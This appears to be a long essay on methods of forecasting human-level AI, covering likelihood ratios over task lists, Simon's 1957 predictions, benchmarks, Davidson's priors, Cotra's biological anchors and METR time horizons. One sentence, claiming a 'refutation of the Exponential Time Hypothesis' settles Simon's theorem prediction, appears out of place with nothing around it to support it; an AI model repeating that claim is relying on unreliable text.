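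The verdict on Dreyfus is mixed. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call his criticisms "astoundingly prescient" for 1965, especially on ambiguity, context and how differently people and computers work, but think he pushed his predictions to extremes. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986) that the history Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told was approximately correct, though incomplete. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus said that the attempt to produce general intelligence from rules and facts had failed, but allowed that it might not be impossible. Trained networks have since supported part of his case, because they handle language without hand-written rules, as he might have expected. But they run on digital computers, which he had thought unsuitable.

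### Twenty tasks and a likelihood ratio

A first step is evidence that a goal is near only if the step would have been less likely with the goal still far away. Monkeys would climb trees whether or not anyone was about to fly to the moon, so their climbing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that a moon flight is near. AI accomplishments can be more informative.

Suppose a forecaster names twenty tasks that no machine can do, and finds ten years later that machines can do sixteen of them. Assume, for illustration, that each task had an 80% chance of being done by then if human-level AI is near, meaning within another twenty years, and a 50% chance if it isn't.

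Each finished task multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each unfinished one by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The likelihood ratio for the whole list is therefore:

1.6^16 × 0.4^4 ≈ 47

A forecaster who began with a credence of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) now has a credence of 92% (odds of about 11.8 to 1).

Each unfinished task cancels almost two successes. If machines had done only thirteen of the twenty tasks, the likelihood ratio would be 0.74 and the forecaster's credence would fall to about 16%. The list would then be slight evidence against human-level AI being near, even though machines had mastered most of it.

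Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the tasks are independent, meaning that once we know whether human-level AI is near, success at one doesn't make success at another more likely. Successes at chess, Go and shogi, for example, aren't independent, because a single learning method mastered all three. If the twenty tasks are so alike that they amount to five independent ones, with four done, the ratio is 1.6^4 × 0.4, or about 2.6, and the credence rises only to 40%.

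Choosing the list after seeing what machines can do is even worse. Suppose there are 200 tasks someone might have named, and machines can do half of them even though human-level AI is far off. An enthusiast can still pick sixteen successes from the hundred available. The enthusiast could do the same if human-level AI were near, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the credence should stay at about 20%.

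The 50% figure is the weak point in this calculation, since nobody has a theory from which to derive it. Dreyfus's objection is probably best understood as an argument that the figure should be higher, because machines master the easy tasks first and would have mastered them anyway. People who agree about every item on a list can still disagree greatly about how much it proves, depending on the figure they choose. Raising it to 75% reduces the ratio for sixteen successes out of twenty from 47 to 1.15, and the final credence from 92% to 22%.

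### Choosing the tasks

A forecaster can avoid the worst of these problems by naming the tasks in advance, choosing varied ones and counting the failures. It also helps to record whether anyone tried each task, since a task may remain undone because nobody would pay for it, as with Papert's print readers.

The method behind a success matters too. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, contrasts a history of the field written as a geography of the tasks AI systems have performed with one organised by the functions an intelligent system needs, such as recognition and problem solving. A long list of tasks may reflect very little progress on those functions. Engineers who write a separate program for each of twenty tasks have mostly shown that they can program each task, which they could do with human-level AI still a long way off. It would be much harder for one system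 to learn all twenty without a fairly general method. This is the main reason the record of language models is better evidence than the record up to 1990, when a chess program could only play chess.

Forecasters also tend to choose tasks that are hard for people, but this is a poor guide to what is hard for machines. In the 1980s Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Armstrong and colleagues describe this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, as the principle that high-level reasoning takes very little computation, while perception and movement take enormous amounts. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement, which now feel effortless because they are mostly unconscious. He saw abstract reasoning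 as a recent addition that people do slowly and badly.

The paradox helps explain why capable people were so optimistic in the 1950s. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, had seen computers do mathematics that only highly trained people could do. They had no obvious reason to think that understanding English would be much harder. These accomplishments were almost certain whether or not human-level AI was near, but the organisers mistook them for unlikely ones. The paradox isn't permanent, though. Neural networks have since become good at recognising objects, so the list of accomplishments now includes a machine that can see.

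People can bias a list in the opposite direction by removing tasks once machines have done them, a habit known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up around 1970 by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Papert had noticed the same habit. If a machine plays chess well, a sceptic can say it was programmed and didn't learn. If it did learn, the sceptic can say it learned under special conditions, "always demanding one more line of proof".

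Someone who drops the sixteen finished tasks from the list makes the enthusiast's mistake in reverse, by counting only the failures. The four failures give a likelihood ratio of 0.4^4, or about 0.026, and a credence below 1%.

Sometimes, though, people are right to think less of a task after a machine has done it. Many had assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the best chess players. The machine that did so had chess knowledge, special hardware and a very fast search, which showed that chess doesn't require broad intelligence. It was then reasonable to treat chess as weaker evidence than before. But people should apply the same standard to the tasks still on the list, some of which may also need less intelligence than they suppose.

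### Asking how far there is to go

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson asked researchers what share of the distance to human-level abilities AI had covered in twenty years, rather than counting the tasks it could do. His own answer, for the parts of AI that deal with probability, was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports that the researchers mostly gave figures below 10% for their own subfields, and that only one had seen progress speed up.

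If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years and continues at the same speed, the time remaining is:

T × (1 − f)/f

With T = 20, an answer of 10% implies 180 more years and an answer of 5% implies 380. Nobody can answer the question precisely, yet a difference of only five percentage points moves the forecast date by 200 years.

The results also depend heavily on who is surveyed. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares Hanson's informal survey of about fifteen experts with a much larger 2016 survey that included a similar question. The same extrapolation gives about 372 years to human-level AI using Hanson's survey and 36 using the larger one. AI Impacts also warns that some subfields important to human-level AI may not exist yet, and that machines may reach human level in a few subfields long before the others.

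One strength of Hanson's method is that he asks people about work they know well, but it doesn't escape the first-step problem. To say that a field has covered 5% of the distance, one must know the total distance. Dreyfus thought that optimists didn't know this, and pessimists don't know it either. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy in people and machines, told Hanson that her subfield had covered about 5% of the distance in twenty years. Her research used puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" Within about a decade, language models not designed for the purpose could solve many puzzles of this sort. This doesn't prove that they reason by analogy as well as people do, but it suggests that progress wasn't a steady 5% every twenty years.

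### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Simon gave a famous list of AI accomplishments in a November 1957 lecture, which he wrote with Newell and published the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces long extracts. Simon said that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that in a visible future they would handle every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds. His evidence included a program that found proofs in logic, another that told two printed characters apart, and a third that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". It also included a computer that designed small electric motors and one that composed music in the style of Palestrina.

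These accomplishments were weak evidence for human-level AI. Simon chose them after the fact, and most came from separate programs that each did one thing. He did warn his audience that successful examples were "still very few". He also made four predictions for the next ten years, which was more useful than what most people do with such a list.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late |
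| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Arguably in 1996, when a program settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s; beyond dispute by 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics value highly | No agreed date; in 1997 an audience took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
| Most psychological theories will take the form of programs, or of statements about programs | Not literally true then or since |

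The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis settles the second prediction, since nobody could call that result unimportant. The fourth is the hardest to judge. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon as saying he regarded programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories, and they remark that this was a bold claim for almost anyone but him. Psychologists did come to describe the mind as an information processor, which was part of what Simon had hoped for, but most of their theories are still not programs.

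None of the four predictions came true by 1967. In the emails published as Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon still called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That assessment is defensible if the dates are ignored, because machines have now done what the first two predictions required and probably the third. But the dates were part of the predictions, and anyone who had relied on them when planning would have made a serious mistake.

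The list was quite good evidence against Simon's conclusion. He fixed it in advance and had every reason to pick tasks he thought machines would soon manage. Machines had managed none of the four by 1967, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.026 with the illustrative probabilities. Someone who checked the list then should have become much less confident that human-level AI was near, and would have been right.

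### The tasks in the 2016 survey

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks. This list is much better than Simon's because it is longer and more varied, and the forecasters didn't choose the tasks. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 352 researchers' answers and concluded that, taken as a whole, they had got progress "just right".

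Individual tasks went less smoothly. The researchers' typical estimates for some of them were:

| Task | Expected time from 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play Angry Birds better than the best people | 3 years | Still not done in 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 4 years | A program beat tables of top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | About 6 years | Still not done in 2023 |
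| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | Nearly 10 years | Done by about 2022 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 34 years | Done within 10 years |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | About 43 years | By 2026, systems were proving major theorems, but people usually chose the problems |

Although the researchers had known about Moravec's paradox for decades, they expected machines to fold laundry long before they could do advanced mathematics. The errors partly cancelled out, so the overall forecast could look accurate in 2023 even though many of its parts were wrong.

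Whether an AI has accomplished a task can also depend on the task's exact wording. The survey asked when a program would beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II at least half the time, given only a video of the screen. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar outplayed 99.8% of ranked players, but it received information about the game directly and hadn't shown that it could reliably beat the very best. Newspapers could reasonably have reported this as a triumph even though, on a strict reading of the survey's wording, the task had not been done.

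By 2023 the survey gave little reason to change one's mind, because AI had progressed through its list roughly as expected. The later results in mathematics are more informative. Researchers who expected to wait until about 2050 or 2060 must have thought that these tasks needed abilities that AI was nowhere near having. Either AI has those abilities sooner than they expected, or mathematics needs less than they thought, as chess did, and both are probably true to some extent. The two mathematical tasks also overlap so much that they should count as little more than one piece of evidence. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put almost the same questions to 2,778 researchers, so it provides a newer list, fixed in advance, to check progress against.

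### Two recent benchmarks

Most current lists of accomplishments consist of benchmark scores. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions in many academic subjects. When it appeared in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains mathematical problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

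Benchmarks meet some of the conditions for a good list. Their makers fix the questions before testing a new model, and the score counts every failure. But the exam's 2,500 questions are far from independent. They all have short answers that a computer can check, and a single improvement in training may help with hundreds of them at once. If they were independent, and a model had an 80% chance of answering each one correctly if human-level AI was near and a 50% chance if it wasn't, a score of 74.2% would give a likelihood ratio of about 10^122, making it almost certain that human-level AI was near. It would be safer to treat the exam as a few tasks, or even as one.

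Humanity's Last Exam tested candidate questions on the leading models and rejected those the models could answer. An early score near zero was therefore partly a result of this selection, and it doesn't show that models started 92% short of expert knowledge.

Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and competitors watch, and can train models on similar questions even if they never see the real ones. This makes a high score more likely whether or not human-level AI is near. The effect is the same as raising the 50% in the example to 75%, which removed almost all of the sixteen successes' value as evidence.

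The speed of the improvement is harder to explain away. Someone who believed in 2025 that models could only repeat what they had read should have given a very low probability to near-perfect scores on new research-level problems fourteen months later, so those scores are strong evidence against that belief. But a hypothesis like Dreyfus's, that machines will master whatever people can state exactly and then stop, predicts high scores on mathematics as strongly as the forecast of human-level AI does. A perfect score on a benchmark of this kind therefore gives us no reason to prefer the forecast to Dreyfus's hypothesis.

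### What benchmarks leave out

Automatically marked benchmarks need an answer key, so they leave out most work in which people disagree about what a good answer is, such as deciding which research project to fund, bringing up a child or running a small firm through a bad year. Tasks with checkable answers are also the easiest to train models on, so high scores on them may be weak evidence of how well models can do other work.

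Most benchmarks also give the model a complete problem to solve in one sitting. A person at work often has to notice that there is a problem, find out who knows about it, remember what went wrong before, and get better at the job over several years. Evaluators have begun to use much longer tasks, but METR still found models weaker at work that calls for judgment. A model that gets 95% of questions right may be better than most specialists on average and still be too unreliable for a job like accounting, where inventing one figure in twenty would be unacceptable.

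Physical skills are missing too, although this matters less for forecasts of cognitive performance alone. Folding a shirt takes a lot of perception and planning as well as hands, so it isn't obvious whether it counts as a physical or a cognitive skill.

These omissions suggest which tasks a forecaster should put on the next list, but they don't show that machines lack the missing abilities. Dreyfus gave everyday language as the clearest example of something digital computers couldn't handle, and he was wrong. A useful task might be for a single AI system to join an unfamiliar organisation, work there for a year with no more supervision than a new employee gets, and leave its colleagues wanting to keep it. Success would be likely if human-level AI were near and rather unlikely if it weren't, and no developer could prepare the system by training it on the answers.

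## Estimating a date without knowing the mechanism

A list of accomplishments may persuade someone that human-level AI is getting closer, but it isn't enough to estimate a date. The obvious way to estimate one is to divide the remaining distance by the speed of progress. A theory of cognition might let forecasters estimate that distance by identifying what machines still lack. Without one, they need a substitute, and some people doubt that there is one.

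### An unknown distance

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks likens AI research to aviation. He compares early research to flight in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (the training of large neural networks) to an engine good enough for powered flight. Achieving human-level AI, in his analogy, is like reaching the Moon, which requires inventing rockets because better aeroplanes will never get there.

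Brooks adds that we can't estimate how hard human-level AI will be to build, because we don't know what technology it needs. He thinks we are as ignorant about this as people were about spaceflight two hundred years ago, when no one could have given a convincing argument about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. The answer depended partly on Earth's gravity. If Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, its surface gravity would double, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit.

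This is a good objection to anyone who is sure of an early date, but it applies equally to Brooks, who is sure that human-level AI will be out of reach "for a long, long time". If nobody can estimate the difficulty, he can't know that it is great. He also assumes, as Dreyfus did, that present methods can't reach human-level AI.

A theory doesn't always provide a date either. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, which let engineers calculate what a rocket would need to leave Earth. People landed on the Moon 66 years later, and would probably have taken much longer without the Cold War.

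Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that we can predict that human-level AI will arrive, but not when. We can predict its arrival because people keep working on the problem and making progress, and brains show that it has a solution. The date depends on many more facts, and missing just one of them can ruin the estimate. He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, we couldn't use it to predict when the disaster would happen, because nobody knows what the minimum is now.

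But someone who can't name the year can still assign a probability to each year. *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the dispute, reports that Yudkowsky himself gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Ignorance about timing is a reason to spread probability over many years, but it doesn't determine how widely to spread it or which years should get the most.

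### Grind and insight

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of progress, grind and insight. Grind comes from applying more effort and resources, and people can often predict it quite well. Project managers, for example, are good at estimating how long a project will take, at least if they aren't working on it themselves. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is grind on a huge scale, and it is regular because the efforts of many engineers average out. Insight is harder to predict because it requires a new idea, which nobody can schedule.

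Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of insight. This conjecture, which has implications for how prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859, and mathematicians had studied it for a century and a half without proving it. Armstrong and colleagues asked how anyone would predict when somebody would prove it. They argued that dated forecasts of human-level AI are much less reliable if it needs ideas of that sort than if it needs only grind.

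The answer turned out to be 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the proven lower bound on the proportion of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". By October, AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, which Quanta Magazine covered in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

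On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that just a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

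So Armstrong and colleagues were right that it is hard to predict when an insight will come. The forecasters expected something that was days away to take about nine years. Their error shows that uncertainty about a date is not always a reason to expect a later one, even though many AI predictions have come true late or not at all.

The proof also blurs the distinction between grind and insight. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Alpöge chose where to look, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial late suggestion. The proof still required new ideas, but at least one came from a machine, and a company can run more machines by spending more money. If AI systems can find the ideas that AI research needs, insight will depend partly on resources that forecasters can measure. Forecasters still won't know how many ideas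 are missing or how much searching each one will take.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this kind of search, because a computer can reject every faulty proof. Ideas for better learning methods are fairly easy to test too, using small models. The philosophical progress that Deutsch thinks is missing would be much harder to recognise. The proof also didn't bring much understanding. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

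### Starting from ignorance

One way to estimate a date is to ignore how AI works. Tom Davidson did this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. He asked what someone should believe about the future if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that it had not yet succeeded.

The classic method comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only how often it has risen before. His rule is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then take the fraction of successes. After 70 years of failure to build human-level AI, this rule would put the chance of success next year at 1/72.

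Laplace's rule gives early probabilities that are far too high. It implies that AI research had a 50% chance of success in its first year and 91% in its first ten. For a rule meant to express ignorance, it also depends too much on an arbitrary choice, the length of each attempt. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%, and if each lasts two years, it falls to 83%.

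Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible first-year chance, 1/N. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is:

1/(N + n/v)

The number v controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. Davidson prefers v = 1, which is like imagining N earlier years with one success among them. After n more years without a success, the record is one success in N + n years, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n). His central value for the first-year chance is 1/300, so N is 300. If we count 70 years of failure from 1956 to 2026, next year's chance is 1/370.

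For a longer period, multiply the chances of failing in each year:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving a chance of success within ten years of 10/379, or about 2.6%. In general, when v = 1, the chance of success within m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). There are 74 years from 2027 through 2100, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2100 is 74/443, or about 17%.

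| First-year chance | Next year | Next ten years | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 6.5% |

The starting probability matters far more than the 70 years of failure. If a forecaster starts with an annual chance of 1/300, those 70 years lower it by less than a fifth. Someone who thinks human-level AI is very unlikely this century therefore can't justify that belief just by pointing to researchers' failure so far. They must have expected, before the work began, that it would take many centuries.

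Davidson chose the first-year chance by comparing AI with other projects. For example, he listed eleven ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientists had deliberately pursued, and they took a median of 75 years to achieve. A first-year chance of 1/300 is more cautious, since it gives only a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years. He considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable and admitted that all his comparisons were weak. One weakness is that the median leaves out unfinished projects, so it probably understates how long success usually takes.

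He also tried counting effort instead of years, so that a year in which developers use far more computing power than before counts as many attempts. Looking ahead from the end of 2020, he put the chance of arrival by 2036 at 4% if he counted years, 8% if he counted researchers' work and 15% if he counted computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

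Davidson uses imaginary yearly draws from a lottery to spread credence over how much effort human-level AI might take. In a forum discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of his model, one commenter calls the approach useless because the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense. AI research is not a lottery with one draw a year, but the model doesn't require it to be. Davidson argues that a different way of spreading credence would give similar results from similar starting assumptions.

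A more serious problem is that the model leaves out what AI can already do. It assigns a 1/370 chance to human-level AI arriving next year, whether the best program can barely play draughts or can help prove the Riemann hypothesis. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the systems of the time were so far from human level, but by 2026 it probably makes them too low.

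Davidson meant the result as a prior, to be combined with other evidence. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of arrival within twenty years is 20/389, or about 5%. The earlier example of sixteen completed tasks out of twenty had a likelihood ratio of 47 if the tasks were independent and 2.6 if they were equivalent to only five independent ones. The first ratio raises the credence from 5% to 72%, and the second to 12%. Even forecasters who agree on a prior therefore have to judge how strong AI's accomplishments are as evidence.

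### Biological anchors

Another approach uses the brain to estimate how far off human-level AI is. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when a developer could afford that much.

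Cotra based the first estimate on several "biological anchors". The lowest was the computation a brain performs as a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for about a billion seconds (32 years), this comes to 10^24 operations, which she raised to around 10^28 because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41 operations, a figure related to Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. Most of her anchors fell between these two. They assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and differed mainly in how long the network had to work on a task before it could learn whether it had done well. Each round of feedback takes far more computation when tasks last years than when they last seconds.

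Cotra weighted each anchor and combined them. *Biological Anchors* reports the resulting probability of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was misguided, because machines and brains use computation so differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought that comparing computation was no better, and that it only looked more reasonable because we know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy. Moravec had already tried something similar. In 1988 he estimated that matching a brain would take 10^13 operations a second and that supercomputers would be that fast by about 2010. They got there in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. (Moravec's defenders point out that he expected it only once such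 power was cheap, around 2030.)

Yudkowsky also noticed that Cotra's median was about thirty years away. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts of AI always are.

The power comparison goes too far, because developers have found that networks generally get better with more training computation, while nobody has found that AI improves as its electricity supply grows. Cotra therefore had a reason to measure progress in operations, although this doesn't make the brain a good guide to how many operations are needed. Yudkowsky's stronger point was that an estimate based on today's methods is likely to be too high, because people learn better methods and seldom forget them.

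*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, compares Cotra's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Her assumptions implied that effective computation, which reflects both the amount of computation and how efficiently methods use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was fairly close on spending and the price of computing. Her main mistake was to assume that methods would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3.

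Cotra's evidence on methods came mostly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it seemed a broader and harder problem. Later research suggested that methods instead improve faster on difficult tasks, because more of the easy gains remain. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

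It is easy to see how much this one number matters. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model had to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, starting from the 10^23 operations it took to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. If effective computation grows g-fold every year, the time needed is:

12/log₁₀(g) years

With g = 3.6 this is about 22 years, so the date is 2042. (Cotra's own median was later, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades.) With g = 10.7 it is about 12 years, or 2032. If we correct only Cotra's figure for methods, g is about 8.3 and the answer is 13 years. Her forecast therefore depended heavily on the figure for methods, which she had barely researched.

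Recent training runs also show how much better methods matter. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had usually been too high. Growth from 10^23 to 10^26 in six years is only about 3.2-fold a year. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, 10^26 operations in 2026 could achieve as much as about 7 × 10^28 in 2020. This is more than Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime, but only about a millionth of the 10^35 that twelve orders of magnitude implies.

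Cotra was right that progress would be smooth enough to measure. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that nothing since 2020 has looked like the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected. But the rate of progress is now much better known than the amount of compute needed for human-level AI. Nobody can test whether 10^35 FLOP is the right estimate until human-level AI arrives or developers pass that figure without achieving it.

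### Time horizons

A third method is to extend a trend in what AI systems can do. METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure for this purpose. METR gives AI models tasks that it has already timed skilled people doing. Each model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, roughly following a curve:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person takes, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. It measures the difficulty of the work in human time, not how long the model runs.

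The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Growing from 1 hour to 27 in those twenty months takes about 4.75 doublings, or roughly one every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than METR's figure, but the two measurements used different tasks.

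The table extends the trend, starting from 27 hours. Its last column uses METR's first estimate of the doubling time, seven months, which was based on models from 2019 to early 2025.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
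| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | Spring 2030 | Summer 2033 |

If the trend continues and time horizon is the right measure, a forecaster can be vague about what human-level AI requires and still get a fairly narrow range of dates. A career is 480 times as long as a month, but at the faster rate AI would reach those two horizons less than three years apart. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also doubts that AI needs a horizon of many years, since people can divide most large projects into shorter jobs.

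There are good reasons to doubt both conditions. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers METR can check. Human-level AI has to match people in virtually all domains, and a trend in programming may not hold for running a school. METR found that models were weaker at work that calls for judgment, though they are also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

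The estimates also become less certain as the tasks get longer. Paying several experts to spend a week each on one task is expensive, so there are fewer long tasks to measure. The people METR times may also be new to a problem, so a task measured at 27 hours might take someone who had worked on the same software for years a fraction of that time.

A 50% success rate isn't enough for most jobs. If β = 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours succeeds 90% of the time only on tasks of up to 3 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. But if the horizons at these higher success rates double as quickly as the 50% horizon, a stricter standard only delays the forecast date. Raising the 99% horizon from 16 minutes to 27 hours would take 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the faster rate.

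Even a perfectly measured trend might not continue. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law does well on this test because it is hard to think of small changes that would have broken it. The trend in time horizons is newer and looks more fragile. If investors had lost interest in AI in 2023, progress would almost certainly have been slower. Spending can't multiply every year forever, but AI systems now help with AI research, which could speed the trend up. A forecaster can't tell from the trend alone which effect will be larger.

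Time horizons are still better evidence about the next year or two than either of the other methods, because they measure the abilities of actual systems and METR can check each prediction within months. They are much weaker evidence about when AI will match people at everything else.

### The record of expert judgement

Forecasters could also ask experts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even after excluding those later than 2100, and showed no sign of converging. Over a third were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

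It can be reasonable to keep forecasting that human-level AI is about twenty years away, though this is often taken as proof that AI forecasters are foolish. If the chance of arrival is 3.4% every year, the median is always twenty years ahead, however long people have already waited. The chance of waiting sixty years without it arriving would be (1/2)^3, or one in eight. So a long run of such forecasts is evidence that they were too optimistic, but not overwhelming evidence.

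Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Many people have repeated this finding, but it came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the database didn't record who was an expert. It did have a column for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority". Sixty-two predictions did and 33 did not, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the 2012 paper. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec all appeared in both groups, because they had relied on authority for some predictions and given other reasons for the rest.

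Armstrong then compared the predictions again by type of forecaster, and Grace published the results:

| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, though the numbers in each are small. Researchers who chose to work on human-level AI are the most optimistic, perhaps because they know more about it or because people who think a goal is remote seldom spend their careers on it. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether any group was more accurate. After the correction, it is no longer evidence that experts know no more than anyone else, but it isn't evidence that they know more either.

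There are other reasons to be cautious about expert dates. Armstrong and colleagues cite research showing that experts judge best when a task repeats often, divides into parts and gives quick feedback. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but no forecast of human-level AI has yet come true. AI experts should do better if they predict smaller things, such as the cost of computing or next year's time horizon, and then combine them with a model. Cotra did this and made a mistake, but her approach allowed others to find and correct it.

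Surveys avoid one fault of the old database, which included predictions only from people who had chosen to publish them. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. A shift of thirteen years between the two surveys suggests that neither date was very reliable.

The wording of the question made an even larger difference. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Researchers who had thought carefully about either question should have given much closer answers, so a forecaster shouldn't treat 2047 as the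 field's considered judgement. The survey is better evidence that AI researchers as a group don't rule out human-level AI within a few years or confidently expect it by a particular date. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

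## Whether arrival can be recognised without a theory of mind

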